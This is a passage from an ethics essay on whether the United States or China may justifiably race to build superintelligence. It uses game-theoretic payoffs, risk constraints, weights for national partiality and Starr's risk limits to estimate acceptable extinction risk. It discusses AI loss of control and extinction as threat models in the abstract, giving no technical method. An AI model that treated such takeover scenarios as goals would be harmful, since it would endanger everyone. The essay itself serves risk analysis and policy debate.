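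Let *L* be the chance that a state loses if both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/*σ*, which measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

If its rival races, the state should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

Suppose the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. The limits are then about 1.6 and 8.9. It takes a much greater fear of catastrophe to pause while a rival races, because the rival will then probably win. Four outcomes are possible:

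- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so bad that both states pause whatever the other does. Here *C* is above 8.9.
- In *Trust*, each state will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it doesn't. Here *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In *Preemption*, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. Here *C* is below 1.6.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. This can happen only when one state is well ahead.

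To see which outcome is plausible, suppose that living under a rival's domination would be 30 per cent as bad for each citizen as dying. Domination is then worse than winning by 0.3 of a death, and death is worse than domination by 0.7, so *C* is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Two equally matched states would be in Trust. Either could safely pause if it were sure the other would too, so the warning in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* is relevant. If domination were more than about 39 per cent as bad as death, the two states would be in Preemption.

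A moderate American lead might make an agreement harder to reach. If *C* stays at 2.3 but one state would win 73 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, the weaker state races whatever the other does, because otherwise it will probably lose, and the stronger one races in reply. If the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time, its lead is large enough for it to pause even while the other races. Greater uncertainty has the opposite effect to a moderate lead. Doubling *σ* puts two equally matched states in Safe Harmony, because sprinting then improves their chances less.

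Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies a great deal. It has only two states, each chooses once, and nobody builds a second superintelligence. It also assumes that one state always wins, so even if both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of ending up under the other's control. A treaty that kept anyone from gaining that kind of power would be much more attractive than a pause is in the model.

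Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise the danger, which would move the world towards restraint. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when governments held the first AI safety summits and founded safety institutes. *Qiushi*'s warning fits the trend they describe, but Trump's remarks in Ireland do not.

### Does racing breach a constraint?

A model in which each country considers only its own interests leaves out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 340 million people and China about 1.4 billion, so roughly four in five of the people a runaway AI could kill live in neither country.

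No government would be racing in order to kill people, so the question, as in the avalanche case, is whether the risk is high enough to breach the constraint against killing. If you pointed a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulled the trigger, you would wrong him even if the gun didn't fire. A government that adds a 1 per cent chance of extinction does the same to every person on earth. Whether we call this a small risk of killing or a serious act of endangering, it needs a very strong justification.

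Under the formula for risky acts, racing would have to save about 41.5 billion people, five times the world's population, to justify a 1 per cent risk. The formula's invented weights may be too severe for a danger that nobody intends, as they were for the drive to buy chocolate, but racing could be justified only if they were far too severe.

Racers could also say, as drivers can, that almost everyone benefits, since a cure for cancer would help people everywhere. But people outside the race would probably get the cure eventually even if nobody raced. So we should weigh the extra danger of racing against the value of getting the benefits sooner. On the figures above, getting them a year sooner would justify an added risk of up to 0.36 per cent if we only count expected deaths, and up to about one in 140,000 if we apply the constraint.

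### Is domination bad enough to override it?

A government might admit the breach and claim a supreme emergency. By Primoratz's standard, only the extermination or expulsion of a people qualifies, and becoming the world's second most powerful country would fall far short of that.

Permanent totalitarian rule is a harder case. Primoratz excluded enslavement from moral disasters because enslaved people can still hope for freedom, and superintelligence might take away that hope. It would be reasonable to treat such rule as a moral disaster too, but a government would need evidence that its rival intended to impose it and could succeed. The evidence about China's aims is thin, and the doubts about theft and small leads apply to China's chances of domination as much as to America's.

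If fear of a rival's victory justifies America in racing, it also justifies China. A Chinese leader could point to the American promise to win, and to a plan for negotiating with China from a position of strength, and conclude that his own people faced domination. People in other countries, such as Brazil, bear the danger from both. A government has not shown that racing is its last resort unless it has seriously offered a mutual pause, with some way to check that both sides keep to it.

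### How much favouritism would it take?

The remaining defence is that a government may put its own people first. The following example uses invented numbers. It at first leaves out the constraint and only compares gains with losses.

Suppose racing reduces the chance that a rival will dominate the country by *q* and adds a chance *e* that everyone dies. Domination costs each citizen a fraction *d* of what death would. There are *H* citizens and *F* foreigners, each citizen's interests count *w* times as much as a foreigner's, and foreigners don't care who wins. The gain from racing is then *w* × *H* × *q* × *d*, and the loss is *e* × (*w* × *H* + *F*). Racing passes only if

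*e* < *wHqd* / (*wH* + *F*).

For the United States, *H* is 0.34 billion and *F* is 7.96 billion. Let *q* and *d* both be 0.3. If citizens count the same as foreigners, the highest acceptable risk is

0.34 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 8.3 ≈ 0.37 per cent.

If each citizen counts ten times as much, the limit rises to about 2.7 per cent. However large *w* becomes, the limit never goes above 9 per cent, because extinction would kill the citizens too. A president who cared only about Americans would still have to reject a race that added a 10 per cent risk.

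This calculation gives killing foreigners the same weight as failing to help them. Multiplying *F* by a further weight *k*, for harm that the state itself causes, corrects this.

| Weight on citizens (*w*) | Extra weight on harm to foreigners (*k*) | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.04% |

When *w* and *k* are equal, they cancel out and the limit is the same as for an impartial government. Favouritism therefore raises the limit for a racing state only if it is stronger than the constraint against harming foreigners. Most defenders of national partiality hold nearly the opposite. If *k* were 500, roughly as in the formula for risky acts, a state that gave its citizens ten times the weight of foreigners could add a risk of only about one in 13,000.

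The least realistic assumption is that foreigners don't care who wins. Many people in Taiwan, Japan and Europe would dread Chinese domination as much as Americans would. Suppose everyone outside China would gain as much as an American does from an American victory, and the 1.4 billion people of China would lose as much. The limit for an impartial government (with *w* and *k* both 1) would then rise from 0.37 per cent to about 6 per cent. This is a much better argument for racing than national partiality, and it is closer to what Aschenbrenner meant by "the free world". But it assumes that Indians, Nigerians and Brazilians would be content with American domination. If they would dislike both American and Chinese domination, they would gain only by the amount that they think Chinese domination is worse.

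Revising the other numbers could raise or lower the limits. If winning brings no decisive advantage and *q* is 0.05, every limit in the table falls to a sixth of its value. If domination would be as bad as death, every limit more than triples. Counting future generations makes extinction worse, and also makes domination worse if it would last as long as they do.

### Would China race anyway?

The argument depends most on *e*, which depends on what China would do. We can estimate *e* with the model of Roussel and colleagues, again using two equally matched states, with *σ* at 0.1, and treating every loss of control as an extinction. The last assumption exaggerates the danger, since their 15 per cent includes lesser disasters. In the model, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

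If China will race whatever America does, an American pause leaves an 82 per cent chance that a reckless Chinese project wins, and a 12.3 per cent chance of extinction. If America races too, a reckless project is certain to win and the chance of extinction rises to 15 per cent, an increase of only 2.7 percentage points. The table compares this with two other possibilities, keeping *d* at 0.3 and *k* at 1.

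| What China does | Extinction risk added by racing | Fall in the chance of domination | Limit if *w* = 1 | Limit if *w* = 10 | Limit if only citizens count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races regardless | 2.7% | 27 points | 0.3% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Pauses regardless | 12.3% | 32 points | 0.4% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Races only if America does | 15% | 7.5 points | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

America should race only if China is certain to race and only American lives count. If each American counts for ten foreigners, racing is narrowly unjustified even if China is certain to race. If China would have paused, the risks of racing outweigh the benefits even for Americans. The balance is much worse if the American race causes the Chinese one, because America then gets all the extra danger and hardly any extra safety from domination.

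These results depend on the 15 per cent chance that a reckless winner loses control. If that chance were only 5 per cent, pure self-interest would favour racing even against a rival that paused. Racing would still fail if *w* were 10.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the possibility in the last row most seriously. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they think no government is in that position. They are right that the evidence doesn't justify certainty that China will race regardless, but it doesn't justify certainty that China would pause either. A government that doesn't know should try to find out, for example by proposing an agreement and seeing whether China will accept inspections. Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing any discoveries about alignment. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence,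 and in the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

"They would have done it anyway" is also a weaker defence for a deontologist than it looks from the table. If both states race, there is a 7.5 per cent chance that an *American* system kills everyone. America's decision to race adds only 2.7 points to the total risk because it makes a Chinese system less likely to kill everyone. Constraints apply to what an agent itself does, so America can't simply subtract the killings it prevents China from committing. The defence still has some force, because the possible victims are the same people and many of them would have died anyway. But a government that races should at least admit that it is imposing a risk of 7.5 per cent, not 2.7.

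### Who sets the limit?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) object to this way of thinking in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and of speculative extinction risks to discard limits that engineers have relied on since the early nuclear age. An unreliable AI system in a power station or a military headquarters starts to look acceptable if the alternative is defeat or the end of the world. But a country that uses such a system may become less secure, because adversaries can exploit its flaws.

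Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr also faced an arms race, but he didn't conclude that anything was permissible if it kept America ahead. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

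A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade gives each person about a 1 per cent chance of dying from it each year, a hundred times Starr's limit. Even the 2.7 per cent that a strongly partial state could accept in the worked example is 27 times the limit when spread over ten years. Starr's limit is also generous for this purpose. Applied to the whole world, it would allow 830,000 expected deaths a year, and he proposed it for power stations, which cannot kill everyone at once.

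So extinction risk does not have to weaken safety limits. Anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate seriously and applies Starr's standard must conclude that AI development is already far too dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West would not argue this way, because they regard the estimates as speculative. Their objection is most convincing against people who cite extinction as a reason to hurry, and much less convincing against Dung, Rendall and Roussel, who cite it as a reason to stop or slow down.

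They are also right to ask who chooses the numbers. Changing *w* from 1 to 10 makes the acceptable risk seven times larger, and an official could make that change in a spreadsheet without the public knowing. Starr's answer was democratic deliberation, which works reasonably well for a power station, where most of the people in danger can vote. But an American election would give the other 7.96 billion people no vote on *k*.
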